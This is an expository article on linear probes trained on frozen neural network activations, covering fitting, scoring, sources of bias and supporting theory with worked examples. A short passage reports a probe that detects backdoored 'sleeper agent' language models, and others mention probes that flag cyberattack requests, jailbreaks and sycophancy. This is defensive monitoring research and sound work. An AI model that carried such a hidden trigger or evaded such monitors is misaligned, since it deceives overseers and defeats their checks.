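# Linear probes on frozen neural representations: what they recover and where they are biased

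## Linear probes, frozen representations and the sources of error

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network while the network's weights stay fixed. It predicts a known property of the input, such as the latitude of a town or the presence of a lion in a photograph, from a weighted sum of those activations. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), and probing is now among the most common ways to study what networks represent. Probes are easy to fit, but it is harder to know what a good score proves and how large an error to expect when the network's representation does not match the predicted property.

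### Activations, layers and token positions

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting numbers, called activations, to the next layer. For an input x, the activations at a chosen point in the network form a vector h(x). Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the same input always yields the same vector, and h(x) is called a frozen representation.

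In a language model, a probe reads the vector at a chosen layer and token position, for instance layer 8 at the last token of a person's name. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) keeps a separate vector for each one at every layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the token's initial embedding plus everything that the modules of the earlier layers have added to it. In Llama-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries.

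### Fitting a probe

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, for example, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) took the names of 39,585 places with known latitude and longitude, ran each name through a Llama-2 model and saved the activations at the name's last token in every layer. This gives one table per layer, with a row for each place and a column for each activation. The labels are the two coordinates of each place. In general, a label is the value of a target function f(x) that the probe should predict. The probe is then fitted to the saved activations and labels, without using the network again or changing its weights.

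The prediction has the form

ŷ = w · h(x) + b

where w contains one weight per activation and b is a constant, the intercept. Researchers have several recipes for choosing w and b.

Ridge regression suits numerical targets. It minimises

Σᵢ (w · h(xᵢ) + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

which is the squared error over the training examples plus a penalty on large weights. The researcher sets the strength λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by cross-validation: they tried candidate values on training examples that the fit had left out. The penalty matters because a probe has thousands of weights and often not many more examples. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), Emneby, Yocum and Allen probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people, with the years rescaled so that guessing the average every time costs an error of about 1. They fitted on 80 percent of the names. Without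 a penalty the mean squared error was 0.05 on those names and 0.38 on the rest. A ridge probe went from 0.27 to 0.28, so it looked worse in training and did better on new names.

Logistic regression is the usual choice for yes-or-no labels. It maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, treats that value as a probability and minimises the cross-entropy, a loss that grows steeply for confident wrong answers. With more than two classes, the probe has one weight vector per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting sums into probabilities.

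A difference of class means needs no optimisation. The researcher subtracts the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the result as w. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues used this method in 2024 on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They obtained one direction by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Prompts with the trigger scored higher than ordinary prompts more than 99 percent of the time when projected onto a direction of this kind.

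### Scoring on held-out data

Scores should come from examples that were not used to fit the probe, as the birth-year figures show. For classifiers, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of correct answers, but it misleads when one class is rare. If 95 percent of prompts are harmless, a probe that always answers "harmless" is 95 percent accurate. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation (the sleeper-agent figure is an AUROC). AUROC also needs no decision threshold, which is convenient in research. A working detector does need one, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that any single threshold gives a tolerable number of false alarms.

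The standard measure for numerical targets is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes for the locations of places around the world reached an R² of 0.881 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.911 in the 70-billion-parameter model. For places within New York City, the same procedure reached 0.219 and 0.359, respectively.

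Whether an R² of 0.6 is high depends on the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score achievable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best score achievable from the full input. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several scientific studies, a task in which both reference points are computable, and probed for the total weight that the studies deserve. On a different mix of studies, the probe's R² dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling dropped from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82 percent after it, so R² fell because the new data contained less information about the target, not because the representation got worse.

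### Origin and uses

Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of image classifiers to predict the same classes as the network itself. They likened these probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without influencing it. In ResNet-50, which sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block. They also used probes to find a fault in a 128-layer network they had built with a shortcut around its first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the skipped half.

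In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to work in 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

Researchers still use probes mainly to measure representations in this way. Probes are also practical as predictors, because the network computes the activations anyway and a probe needs very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed probes of this kind in its Gemini models. The best of them matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They were more elaborate than the baseline, a plain linear probe that averages w · h over all token positions. Existing probe designs, trained on short prompts,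 did poorly on long ones.

A probe used as a detector has to predict well on the inputs it will receive, and it can do so by any means. When someone uses a probe to measure a representation, they want to learn something about the network, so how the probe makes its predictions matters a great deal.

### Present, decodable, used

Researchers have taken a good probe score as proof that the information is present in the activations, that it is linearly decodable, or that the network uses it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

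The presence of information in a layer is the easiest thing to establish with a probe, and the least informative. A fixed network computes each layer from the one before, so by the data processing inequality, no layer can add information about the input. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of an image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. A good probe score therefore shows that the information has survived up to that layer, but a poor score may only mean that a linear probe can't extract it.

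A linear probe directly tests linear decodability, which is whether a weighted sum of a representation's values, plus a constant, can predict the target. This depends on the form in which information is represented, which can improve with depth even though the amount of information cannot increase. In the ResNet-50 experiment, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image before fitting, so the probe had 3 inputs at the start of the network and 2,048 at the last block. Part of the improvement must come from this difference, but the error still fell from 77 to 51 percent across six consecutive blocks of equal width. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of linear decodability has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, location, feature, set of inputs and how small the error must be. A result for latitude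 in the middle layers of one model doesn't support a conclusion about sentiment in the last layer of another.

A network uses a decodable quantity if its later layers draw on that quantity when they compute the output. Fitting a probe cannot show this, because the later layers play no part in the fit. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and criticize much of the literature for conflating the two. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues examined, a least-squares probe recovered its target almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the probe's direction hardly affected the output. Only experiments that alter the activations can determine whether a network uses what a probe recovers.

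### Sources of error

Even as a plain predictor, a linear probe goes wrong in several distinct ways, and the remedies differ.

Approximation bias is the error of the best possible linear readout. Suppose one activation indicates that a sentence is French, another that it is a question, and the target is whether exactly one of these holds. The two activations together determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them gives it, however many labeled examples the probe is trained on.

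Shrinkage bias arises when a probe is trained on limited data with a penalty on large weights. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, most strongly along directions in which the activations vary little. If the target lies mainly along those directions, the probe underestimates how much the target varies, even though a good linear readout exists. More labels reduce this bias.

Both are symptoms of representational misalignment, a mismatch between the representation and the target. Either the target lies partly outside what a linear readout can express, or it lies mostly along directions in which the representation hardly varies. The term does not refer to whether an AI system has the goals its makers intended.

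Variance is the part of the error that depends on which examples were in the training set. The unpenalised birth-year probe had high variance. Increasing the penalty strength λ lowers variance but raises shrinkage bias, so the choice of λ is a compromise between the two.

Confounded labels are harder to detect, since the held-out score can still be excellent. A confound is a property that varies with the label, so the probe may read it instead. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that their own result could be confounded, because a model might represent only which country a place is in. A probe could then add up country memberships, each weighted by that country's latitude, and put every town at the centre of its country. It would score well even if the model contained no map, and ordinary test data would not reveal this because the test towns lie in the same countries as the training towns. To check,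 they left out whole countries in turn. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted position was closer to a town's true position than the town's own prediction was, with 0.5 for random guessing. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for the left-out countries. The probes put those countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark count this as weak evidence for a real spatial representation, and they concede that a hierarchy of membership features could produce the same pattern.

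In the terms above, "bias" has its statistical sense, a systematic error that does not average out over repeated draws of the training data. Machine-learning papers also use the word for the constant b, which Emneby and colleagues, for example, call the bias vector. This constant only adjusts for the averages of the activations and the target and is not an error, so "intercept" is the clearer name. A third meaning is social bias, such as a model's tendency to assume that nurses are women. A researcher may train a probe to detect social bias, but it is a property of the model and its data.

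### Why researchers prefer simple probes

Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network would remove much of the approximation bias. Many researchers still avoid this, mainly because a more powerful probe makes a good score harder to interpret. With enough capacity, the probe can compute the property from other features or memorise the training labels, and its success is then better evidence about the probe than about the network. Barez and colleagues cite an extreme case from Sutter and colleagues (2025), in which a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a network with random weights appear to implement any algorithm the researcher chooses.

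The transformer architecture provides another reason to use linear probes. Its modules begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the next layer could extract a linearly decodable quantity in a single step, though it doesn't necessarily do so. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio noted, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum, and a poor score can't be attributed to an unlucky run of the optimiser.

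Pimentel and colleagues, in work that Belinkov reviews, argued instead for using the most powerful probe available to measure how much information about a property the activations contain, because a weaker probe can only underestimate it. The underestimate is sometimes substantial. Lee and colleagues point to work by White and colleagues (2021), whose nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Belinkov also describes intermediate positions, such as reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity.

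Researchers can check how much predictive accuracy a linear probe loses in each case by also fitting a nonlinear one. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with a nonlinear probe of 256 neurons. For world places in the largest model, it raised R² only from 0.911 to 0.926, and for the dates of news headlines in the smallest model it did worse than the linear probe, 0.467 against 0.564. The linear restriction therefore sacrificed little accuracy for these targets. Linear probes can still have many parameters. Each of Gurnee and Tegmark's had between 4,096 and 8,192 weights per coordinate, enough for what they call substantial memorisation. In the early layers of the image network Inception v3, a single linear probe would have needed several gigabytes of storage, so Alain and Bengio fitted theirs on 1,000 randomly chosen activations instead.

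## Theory with unlimited labels: when a linear readout is exact and when it is biased

As the number of labels grows without limit, variance vanishes. Shrinkage bias also vanishes, because a fixed penalty becomes negligible relative to the growing sum of squared errors. Only approximation bias remains, which depends on the representation, the target and the distribution of inputs. In simple cases, one can calculate it exactly.

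### The best linear readout as a projection

Suppose the inputs x come from a fixed distribution. Write h for the representation h(x), f for the target f(x) and E for an average over that distribution. The best linear readout, ℓ(h) = w · h + b, has the weights and intercept that minimise

E[(f − w · h − b)²]

At the minimum the derivative with respect to b is zero, which gives b = E[f] − w · E[h]. The derivatives with respect to the weights are zero too, which gives

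Σw = c

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c lists the covariance of each activation with the target. If Σ is invertible, the solution is w = Σ⁻¹c. If it is not, because some activations duplicate others, several sets of weights give the same predictions and any of them will do.

The two conditions mean that the error f − ℓ averages to zero and is uncorrelated with every activation. They also have a geometric meaning. Treat each function of the input as a vector, and call two functions perpendicular if their product averages to zero. The linear readouts then form a flat subspace, the span of the activations and the constant 1. Since the error of ℓ is perpendicular to this subspace, ℓ is the projection of the target onto it. Any other linear readout g does worse, by Pythagoras:

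E[(f − g)²] = E[(f − ℓ)²] + E[(ℓ − g)²]

The projection explains a variance of cᵀΣ⁻¹c, so the best R² that a linear probe can reach is cᵀΣ⁻¹c / Var(f).

This derivation does not assume that the target is linear in the activations. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) likewise treats regression weights in general as properties of the data's distribution that exist whether or not a linear model is true.

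### Lost information and nonlinear information

The error of the best linear readout has two parts. Let E[f|h] be the average of the target over all inputs that produce the same vector h. It is the best prediction that any function of h can make. The error of the linear readout is then

f − ℓ = (f − E[f|h]) + (E[f|h] − ℓ)

For any given h, the first bracket averages to zero while the second is a constant, so their product averages to zero and the squares add up:

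E[(f − ℓ)²] = E[Var(f|h)] + E[(E[f|h] − ℓ)²]

Buja and colleagues call the two parts noise and nonlinearity. When the labels are error-free, the noise term, E[Var(f|h)], measures the information about the target that the representation has lost. For example, if a network maps two towns to the same vector, no probe can tell their latitudes apart. Wrong labels also add to this term. The nonlinearity term, E[(E[f|h] − ℓ)²], measures information that the representation still holds but that no weighted sum can extract.

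A richer probe can cure only the nonlinear part. Suppose the probe computes an arbitrary function g(h). The same cancellation gives

E[(f − g)²] = E[Var(f|h)] + E[(E[f|h] − g)²]

Making g more flexible can bring it closer to E[f|h], but g still takes a single value for all inputs that share a vector, so it can't recover the lost information. That requires activations from somewhere else, such as an earlier layer or another token. Using an earlier layer doesn't always help, because a single token's vector, unlike a whole layer, can gain information with depth when attention copies it from other tokens.

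The split is hard to apply in practice because activations are high-precision numbers, and two different inputs rarely produce exactly the same vector. The lost part is therefore close to zero for almost any layer, and a complex enough probe could in principle predict almost anything from the layer's activations. Researchers can only estimate how much information a reasonable probe could recover. The gain from a fitted nonlinear probe over a linear one gives a rough lower estimate of the nonlinear part, since a better nonlinear probe might gain more. Gurnee and Tegmark found a small gain of this kind for world places.

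The nonlinear part also depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. Buja and colleagues show that the best linear weights change with the distribution of inputs if and only if E[f|h] is nonlinear. For example, if the target is the square of a single activation h, and h is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is h − 1/6, with an R² of 0.94. Between 1 and 2, the best line is 3h − 13/6, with an R² of 0.99. Between −1 and 1, the best line is flat and R² is 0. The network and the target are the same in all three cases. A high score on a narrow range of inputs may therefore mean only that a curve is nearly straight over that range. The line fitted between 0 and 1, for instance, predicts 1.83 at h = 2, where the true value is 4.

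Nonlinearity also affects the error bars. Even with error-free labels, a line fitted to a curve changes with the sample of inputs, and textbook standard errors don't account for this. In a regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues found that standard errors that allow for nonlinearity and uneven noise were between 0.58 and 1.84 times as large as the textbook ones.

### The product of two features

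The simplest case in which a linear probe fails completely has two activations, a and b, that are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product ab. This is equivalent to the earlier example of the French sentence and the question, because the product is −1 when exactly one of the two properties holds.

Because a² is always 1, the covariance of a with the target is E[a · ab] = E[b] = 0. The covariance of b with the target is 0 for the same reason. So c = 0, the best weights are zero, and the best linear readout predicts 0 for every input, with an R² of 0. The representation has lost no information about the target, since a and b together determine ab. The entire error arises because the target is a nonlinear function of a and b. Adding ab as a third feature, with a weight of 1, gives an R² of 1.

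Lee and Kondor (2026) simulated this example in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They mixed a and b into 64 activations with a random linear map plus a constant, then used probes to predict whether a and b were equal. A linear probe had an average accuracy of 50.1 percent over the two classes, while a probe with all squares and pairwise products of the activations was right every time.

A linear probe can still fit some products well. If a and b are each +1 in 90 percent of cases, the best linear readout of ab has an R² of 0.78, because both activations are usually +1 and a single −1 usually makes the product −1. The area of a rectangle is also a product, and if the sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives an R² of 6/7, or 0.857. Lee and Kondor measured 0.853 in a simulation with some added noise, compared with 1.000 for a quadratic probe. A linear probe can therefore reach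 an R² of 0.85 even when the target is purely a product.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

The weekday example is less clear-cut, because a linear probe succeeds or fails depending on how the researcher codes the target. Suppose a representation has two activations and places the seven days at equal distances around a circle, so that day k has the activations cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7). (Arrangements of this kind exist in real language models.)

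A linear classifier identifies the day perfectly when each day's weight vector points to that day's place on the circle. The correct day then scores 1, the neighbouring days score cos(2π/7), or about 0.62, and the others score less.

Now let the target be the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. If all days are equally frequent, this number has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. Each activation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/2, and the two are uncorrelated, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ just doubles. The covariance with the day number is −0.5 for the cosine and −½ cot(π/7), about −1.038, for the sine. The best readout is therefore

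ŷ = 3 − 1.00 cos(2πk/7) − 2.08 sin(2πk/7)

It explains a variance of 2 × (0.5² + 1.038²) = 2.656, and R² = 2.656 / 4 = 0.66.

| Day | Cosine | Sine | Number | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5 | 5.25 |
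| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 6 | 4.00 |

Monday and Sunday account for 85 percent of the squared error. They are neighbours on the circle but are numbered 0 and 6, and a weighted sum can't change that much between two adjacent points. Its predictions put Monday after Wednesday.

The two activations again contain all the information needed to recover the day number. Adding their squares and product as inputs to the probe raises R² from 0.66 to 0.87, and adding the cubic terms raises it to exactly 1. The researcher could instead keep the linear probe and predict the day's position on the circle, which also gives an R² of 1. The R² of 0.66 therefore depends on how the days are numbered as well as on the representation.

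A linear probe can also handle only some yes-or-no questions about the days. A straight line cuts the circle into two arcs, so the probe can separate the weekend from the working week but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. It can represent 44 of the 128 ways to divide the seven days into "yes" and "no".

### Conditions under which a linear readout is adequate

A linear readout is exact if the target f is a weighted sum of the activations h plus a constant. For example, a language model computes its logits, the scores for each possible next token, as weighted sums of the final layer's activations, so a linear probe on that layer can reproduce them exactly. If only E[f|h], the expected value of the target given the activations, has this form, the probe still makes errors but has no approximation bias, so no other probe on the same activations would have a lower mean squared error.

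Classification has a well-known case of this kind. Suppose the activation vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix S for both. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 are the difference between two quadratic functions of h. Because the covariance is the same, the quadratic terms cancel, and what remains is

(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ S⁻¹ h + constant

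Logistic regression fits log-odds of this form, so with unlimited labels a logistic probe gives the true probability of each class. The simpler difference-of-means probe uses the weights μ₁ − μ₀, without the factor S⁻¹, so it finds the best direction if the activations vary equally and independently in all directions, but not in general.

Both assumptions matter. If the covariances differ, a quadratic term remains and the best boundary is curved. If the two classes have the same mean and differ only in spread, the best linear probe can be little better than guessing. A class that consists of several separate clusters also violates the condition. The product example is the limiting case, with each class at two opposite corners of a square.

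Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, asked for much more: a representation on which linear probes are perfect for a whole family of tasks at once. They study image networks trained without labels, which learn to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same picture, such as a crop or a recoloured copy. Inputs that every task of interest should label alike form an equivalence class. With K such classes, Dubois and colleagues prove that three properties are together necessary and sufficient for an ideal representation. A linear classifier can tell which of the K classes an input belongs to, all members of a class have the same vector, and the vectors span at least K − 1 dimensions. (The dimensions have to be counted around the average vector, since a constant activation adds nothing to a probe that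 already has an intercept.)

The dimension requirement is the least obvious. Their example has four classes: cats, dogs, oranges and lemons. In two dimensions, a linear classifier may recognise each class but be unable to separate some pairs from the others. The square in the product example has this problem, because a line can separate any one corner from the rest but no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. Adding ab as a third coordinate turns the four corners into a regular tetrahedron, and every grouping of its corners is linearly separable. In general, K classes need K − 1 dimensions, so the seven days of the week would need six. With K − 1 dimensions around the mean, any numerical function of the class is also exactly linear, because the probe has as many adjustable parameters as there are classes.

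With unlimited labels, it makes no difference whether all members of a class share one vector. When labels are limited, sharing a vector helps because a probe that has seen one example of a class labels all the others correctly. The worst-case expected error with n labelled examples and K classes is therefore (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. Dubois and colleagues note that K is probably very large in practice, so using K − 1 dimensions is impractical, and that only some of the tasks in their family are meaningful. Their result is more useful as a guide to design. Raising the dimension of a network's representation from 512 to 2,048 improved linear-probe accuracy on TinyImageNet, a set of small labelled photographs, from 45.8 to 47.6 percent with one training method and from 45.5 to 47.9 percent with another. The theory also predicts that more flexible probes need fewer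 dimensions, and added dimensions did help nonlinear probes less. On a network trained to suit linear probes, replacing the linear probe with a nonlinear one raised accuracy only from 45.9 to 46.4 percent.

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, estimated how much approximation bias remains in practice for 169 vision networks trained without labels. Their "usability error" is the gap in error between the best linear probe on such a network and the same architecture trained directly on the labels, so it includes both information the network has lost and information it encodes nonlinearly. Usability error used to be the largest source of error on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019. Since SimCLR, a training method from 2020, the largest source has been the limited number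 of labels available to the probe. These estimates come from a single benchmark, on which researchers had tuned their networks for years, so the bias may be quite different for a less familiar target.

### Networks with equal outputs

A probe score would mean little if it depended on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Two networks can behave identically and still have different activations, and a target might be linearly decodable in one and not in the other. Lee and Kondor prove that this can't happen at the final layer. Let two networks have final representations h and h* of the same dimension d, and let the matrices Λ and Λ* turn them into output scores. Assume that both matrices have rank d and that the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions. If the scores agree for every input,

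Λ* h*(x) = Λ h(x)

then h* = Gh for a single invertible matrix G. The proof is short. Since Λ* has rank d, one can pick d of its rows that form an invertible matrix and solve for h*. If the output scores include intercepts, the relation can also include a constant shift, which makes it an affine map. Equal softmax probabilities lead to the same conclusion under slightly stronger assumptions.

Any weighted sum of h is thus also a weighted sum of h*, with different weights, so a linear probe with unlimited labels reaches the same R² in both networks. With a penalty on large weights, the R² can differ, because the penalty depends on the coordinates. If the outputs agree only approximately, with a mean squared difference of ε², the representations match linearly to within a mean squared error of ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of Λ*. This guarantee is weak when σ is small, meaning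 that the outputs barely change along some direction of h*.

Lee and Kondor then turn this into a criterion for choosing probes. They require a family of probes to be closed under affine maps, so that any property it can read stays readable after an affine change of coordinates. They also require it to be simple, which they define as a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions. They prove that the only nonzero families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 gives quadratic probes.

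The one-dimensional case illustrates why. Shifting a polynomial or rescaling its input gives another polynomial of the same degree. Exponentials and sine waves also keep their form when shifted, but rescaling turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite-dimensional family can contain them all. In a simulation, Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates of a quadratic target. A full quadratic probe carried over with errors of about 10⁻¹¹, but a probe restricted to 50 selected squares and products, which had no fixed meaning in the new coordinates, fell to an R² of −18.3.

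The word "only" in this theorem depends on its definition of simplicity. Small neural networks of a fixed size are also closed under affine maps, since their first layer can absorb any change of coordinates. The theorem excludes them because the sum of two such networks is generally not a network of the same size. Someone who measures simplicity by the number of parameters has no reason to accept that exclusion.

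Full quadratic probes are too large for most real representations. With 512 activations they have 131,841 parameters, and Lee and Kondor needed 44 minutes to train one. They therefore also used rank-1 quadratic probes, which multiply two weighted sums and add a linear part:

α(u · h + u₀)(v · h + v₀) + w · h + b

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Pythia, a family of small open language models. A subject and verb agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is the product of two number features, one on each word. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied them to both words and fed the resulting 60 scores into a second probe. They took subjects and verbs from different sentences so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a sentence.

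| Model | Linear (AUROC) | Full quadratic (AUROC) | Rank-1 quadratic (AUROC) | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The linear scores are well above 0.5, probably because singular and plural are not equally common, as in the example with 90 percent. The full quadratic probe did worse than the rank-1 version because it had too few labels and overfitted. Its AUROC on the training pairs was at least 0.995 in every model. With enough labels, the full probe would do at least as well as the rank-1 version.

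Lee and Kondor chose agreement because it requires a product, so the gain doesn't show how much quadratic probes help on typical targets. In predicting whether a word is singular or plural from Pythia-70m, a full quadratic probe had an accuracy of 0.917 and a linear one 0.919. For conjunctions such as "singular noun that is the subject", quadratic terms added 0.2 to 2.0 points of AUROC, and cubic terms added at most 0.1 more. A linear readout was nearly adequate for these targets, and the large gains came where the target was defined by a product.

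The affine relation also suggests that a probe trained on one model could be transferred to another. Lee and Kondor trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to Mistral-7B, which is from a different model family, using a linear map fitted on unlabelled text. The AUROC of the sentiment probe fell from 0.975 to 0.972, while that of the probe for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 0.974 to 0.669. The two models don't have equal outputs, so the theorem does not guarantee either result.

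### Linear decodability before the final layer

The theorem applies only when a single linear map takes the representation to the outputs. An earlier layer is followed by nonlinear steps, which can undo a nonlinear change of coordinates. Suppose one network's middle-layer activations include a and b, with values of ±1 as before, and another's include a and ab. The second network can recover b by multiplying, since a · ab = b, so both networks can compute the same outputs. But a linear probe for b has an R² of 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. Lee and Kondor therefore leave open which changes of coordinates are relevant in middle layers, although they ran some of their experiments there.

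The theoretical account in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) has the same limit. It models each token as a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. A token's logit is the inner product of a vector for the preceding text and a vector for the token. The paper shows that training tends to make the differences between token vectors parallel, so that "king" minus "queen" points the same way as "man" minus "woman". This is partly because of gradient descent. If the text vectors stay fixed, learning each difference amounts to the same binary classification problem, and gradient descent drives all the differences towards the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

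The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, with the exponential loss in place of the full cross-entropy. In simulations, the parallel structure emerged even when the concepts had random dependencies on one another. Parallel differences alone do not guarantee that a probe can read a concept, particularly if a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The model describes only the final layer, because it consists only of the vectors that directly produce the logits.

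This limit is a problem because, as Lee and colleagues point out, experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Probes for sentiment and political perspective work best there, and in one 28-layer model, probes for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy peaked at layer 15. Known nonlinear representations, however, were most often found in final layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

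Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer an explanation of linear decodability that could apply to every layer. Attention copies content from one token to another through a linear map, and the final step to the logits is also linear. They prove that any feature decoded through such a linear interface must lie in the same subspace in all contexts. But they count a feature as communicable only if a linear interface can recover it, so the theorem describes the geometry of linearly decodable features without explaining why features are linearly decodable. The architecture does not force them to be. The modules between attention steps apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sums, so they can recover b by computing a product such as a · ab.

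In a more informative experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of its linear output map. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 percent. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too. A linear output map therefore seems to push a network towards linearly decodable representations, and without one, whether they form is a matter of chance. However, the experiment only tested the layer directly before the output, on a single arithmetic task.

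Other proposed explanations go beyond the architecture. Lee and colleagues mention a suggestion by Henighan and Olah (2023) that networks favour linear forms because later layers can retrieve them easily, but describe it as largely speculative. They also report that Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied relations between pairs of things in GPT-J and OLMo-7B, two open language models. A linear map could predict the final vector of a capital from the middle-layer vector of its country, but no such map worked for companies and their chief executives. The relations with a linear form were those whose pairs often appear together in the training data. This is so far a correlation, but it suggests a testable prediction that approximation bias will be larger for facts the training text rarely mentions.

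## Theory with limited labels: bias along weak directions

With limited labels, the penalty on large weights also causes shrinkage bias, even when the target is an exact weighted sum of the activations. One can calculate this bias separately for each direction in which the activations vary.

### Ridge regression in separate directions

The activations in a layer are usually correlated. Principal component analysis removes the correlations by rotating the coordinate axes. Let zᵢ be an input's coordinate along the i-th new axis, measured from the average, and let ηᵢ be the variance of zᵢ, with the largest variance first. The rotation preserves the length of the weight vector, so the ridge penalty is the same in the new coordinates. Suppose the target is exactly linear, f = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … plus a constant. Its variance is the sum of the terms ηᵢθᵢ², where ηᵢθᵢ² is the target's power in direction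 i.

With n labelled examples, and n large enough for the sample's variances and correlations to match the true ones, ridge regression minimises

Σᵢ [nηᵢ(wᵢ − θᵢ)² + λwᵢ²]

apart from a constant. Each direction has its own term, and setting the derivative to zero gives

wᵢ = θᵢ · ηᵢ / (ηᵢ + λ/n)

The probe keeps only the share ηᵢ/(ηᵢ + λ/n) of the target's component in each direction. This share depends on how ηᵢ, the variance in that direction, compares with λ/n, the penalty per example. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) derives the same factor for finite samples, with the sample variances in place of the true ones.

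Take two directions with variances of 1 and 0.01 and a penalty per example of 0.1, for instance λ = 1,000 with 10,000 examples.

| Target lies along | Variance | Share kept | Relative squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | 1 | 1/1.1 = 91% | 0.8% |
| Second direction | 0.01 | 0.01/0.11 = 9% | 83% |

If the target has equal power in both directions, the relative squared bias is 42 percent. The best linear readout has an R² of 1 in all three cases. The bias is larger along the second direction because activations vary a tenth as much along it. Its weight must be ten times as large to produce predictions with the same spread, and the penalty is then a hundred times as large.

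The effect of this bias on the probe's score also depends on the metric. When the whole target lies along the second direction, the predictions are the true deviations from the mean multiplied by 0.09. R² is only 0.17, but the predictions are in the correct order, so a ranking measure such as AUROC would be unaffected. When the target has equal power in both directions, the probe loses most of the part along the second direction and little of the part along the first. The correlation between prediction and target then falls to 0.77, and rescaling the predictions cannot raise it.

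Logistic regression has the same bias. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) rewrites its penalty in coordinates that all have a variance of 1, where each squared weight is divided by the original variance ηᵢ. Dropping the penalty does not remove the bias if a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, because gradient descent then converges in direction to the boundary with the widest margin, which also favours high-variance directions.

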